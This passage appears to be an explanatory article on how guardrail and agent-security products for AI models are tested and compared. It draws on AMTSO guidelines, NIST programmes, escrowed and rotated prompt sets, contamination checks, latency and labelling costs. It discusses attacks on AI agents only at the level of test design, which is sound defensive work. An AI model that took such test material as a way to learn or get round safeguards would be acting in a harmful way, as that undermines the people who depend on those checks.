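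AMTSO adopted guidelines for products that protect AI agents on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. The June draft, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), adds two useful checks. The tester should first confirm that an attack succeeds when the product is switched off. If the AI model refuses the attack by itself, the product gets no credit.

These checks measure what the product adds, which is what a buyer pays for. They also tie the result to one model, because an attack that works on one may fail on another. Waibl and colleagues instead argued that a supervisor should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not it works on a particular model. AMTSO's approach suits a company that has chosen its agent. The Waibl approach is better for a general ranking, though it may credit a product for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

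### Government test programmes

NIST's face recognition tests show that a public body can run a fair comparison for years. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* explains that NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same rate of false matches, then compares how often the algorithms miss a true match. Matching guardrails' false-positive rates applies the same principle. NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months in its main tracks, so developers can't easily try dozens of versions and keep the luckiest.

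The programme also changes its data sets. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) was the sixteenth edition of its report in two years. NIST said it would keep adding data sets, and earlier editions cover some that it no longer uses.

Guardrails would be harder to test this way because people disagree about which prompts are harmful, whereas two photographs either show the same person or don't. A hosted guardrail may also change during the test, unlike an algorithm that the developer has handed over.

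NIST's guidance on AI benchmarks is newer and less specific. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it on language models and agents, and reporting the results. In AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 language models to show how a statistical model can often measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

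None of this is an official method for comparing guardrails. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that explicitly excludes adversarial tests of safeguards.

### Secret prompts and checkable results

Outsiders can't repeat a test exactly if the tester keeps the prompts secret, but publishing them lets vendors train on them. Even secret prompts have to be sent to a hosted guardrail for it to check them, so after one round every hosted vendor in the comparison may have the whole test set in its logs.

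A tester who keeps the prompts private can still publish a table that gives each prompt an anonymous number and lists its category, its label, and every product's verdict or risk score. Outsiders could then recalculate the rates, run paired tests and, if the table includes risk scores, try other thresholds. They couldn't check whether the labels are correct, because that requires reading the prompts.

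The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the tester releases the prompts a year later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the prompts are unchanged. Outsiders can then reproduce the results for downloadable guardrails, but often not for hosted products, because the old versions may be gone.

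Waibl and colleagues released their data only to people who request access. This keeps the prompts out of automatically collected training data, but an approved vendor could still train on them.

Another option is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the data and runs the products. NIST (2026) started such a programme, AITE, in July. Outside organisations supply data that nobody else has, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and users shouldn't expect similar performance on new data.

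An escrow service for guardrails could let a second laboratory repeat a test without releasing the prompts to the public. But vendors would have to hand over their products. That is easy for a downloadable model, but Amazon or Microsoft might well refuse to give an outside body a copy of a commercial service.

Rotating the test set works with hosted products too. AV-TEST uses malware discovered within the previous 24 hours, which leaves vendors little time to prepare. A guardrail tester probably can't write and label prompts that fast, but could replace a third of them each year. Comparing results on the old and new prompts would also help detect contamination. Suppose a product catches 95% of the old prompts and 87% of the new ones, while its rivals fall from 93% to 91%. The new prompts seem to be about two points harder, so the other six points of the product's drop need another explanation.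 The product may have been trained on the old prompts, or it may be weak against some new kind of attack.

Vendors also want to see what their products missed, partly to check the labels. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes how the laboratory lets vendors review missed samples after the test but decides for itself what counts as malware. A guardrail tester who shares missed prompts with vendors should treat those prompts as used up and replace them first.

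### Different buyers and limited budgets

One ranking can't serve the pharmacy, a bank and a company that runs coding agents, because they have different policies and tolerate different delays and numbers of false alarms. Waibl and colleagues criticise CircleGuardBench, another guardrail benchmark, for combining accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks into a single score. A buyer who needs an answer within 100 milliseconds can't tell from such a score which products qualify.

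Speed needs to be measured as carefully as detection. In Red Hat's test, the trained classifier's median delay was about three times the pattern filter's, but its average delay was eight times the filter's because some prompts took much longer than others. Timings also depend on where the systems run. Waibl and colleagues called hosted services from one computer in the United States, while their timings for downloaded models left out network time. When only hosted systems were compared, the speed advantage of specialised guardrails on content moderation fell from about five times to three.

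One response is to test each product against its vendor's claims. A company now trading as NSS Labs says it will match its tests of AI security products to their publicly documented features. This avoids penalising a product for not doing something its vendor never claimed it could do, but a vendor can then get an easier test by claiming less. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST method that helps organisations build evaluations around their own needs. This gives each buyer more relevant results, but other buyers will find them harder to compare.

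A laboratory can test every guardrail on a shared set of prompts and report the results for each category of prompt separately. Buyers can then weight the categories themselves and add a few hundred prompts from their own traffic.

Labelling would be one of the largest expenses. In the pharmacy example, three annotators each spend 30 seconds on each of 7,300 prompts, which takes about 180 hours in total. At $40 an hour, the labels cost $7,300, not including the cost of writing the harmful prompts and setting up the products. Running Alder through 20 tuning trials and two versions of the final test takes 59,000 calls, which cost less than $20, so a tester who can afford the labels has little financial reason to leave a rival untuned.

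Somebody still has to pay for the test. AMTSO lets testers charge vendors but requires them to disclose how they funded the test. Waibl and colleagues received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Buyers in one industry could also share the cost, since ten pharmacies, for example, need much the same test.

A small company can skip most of the procedure if it only wants to avoid a bad purchase. It could run two or three products on 300 ordinary customer questions and 100 harmful requests, which one careful person can label in a few hours. If a product catches 90 of the 100, its true detection rate on such requests is probably between 83% and 94%. This test is far too imprecise for choosing between Alder and Birch, but it would expose a filter that misses half the attacks or a category left off by mistake.
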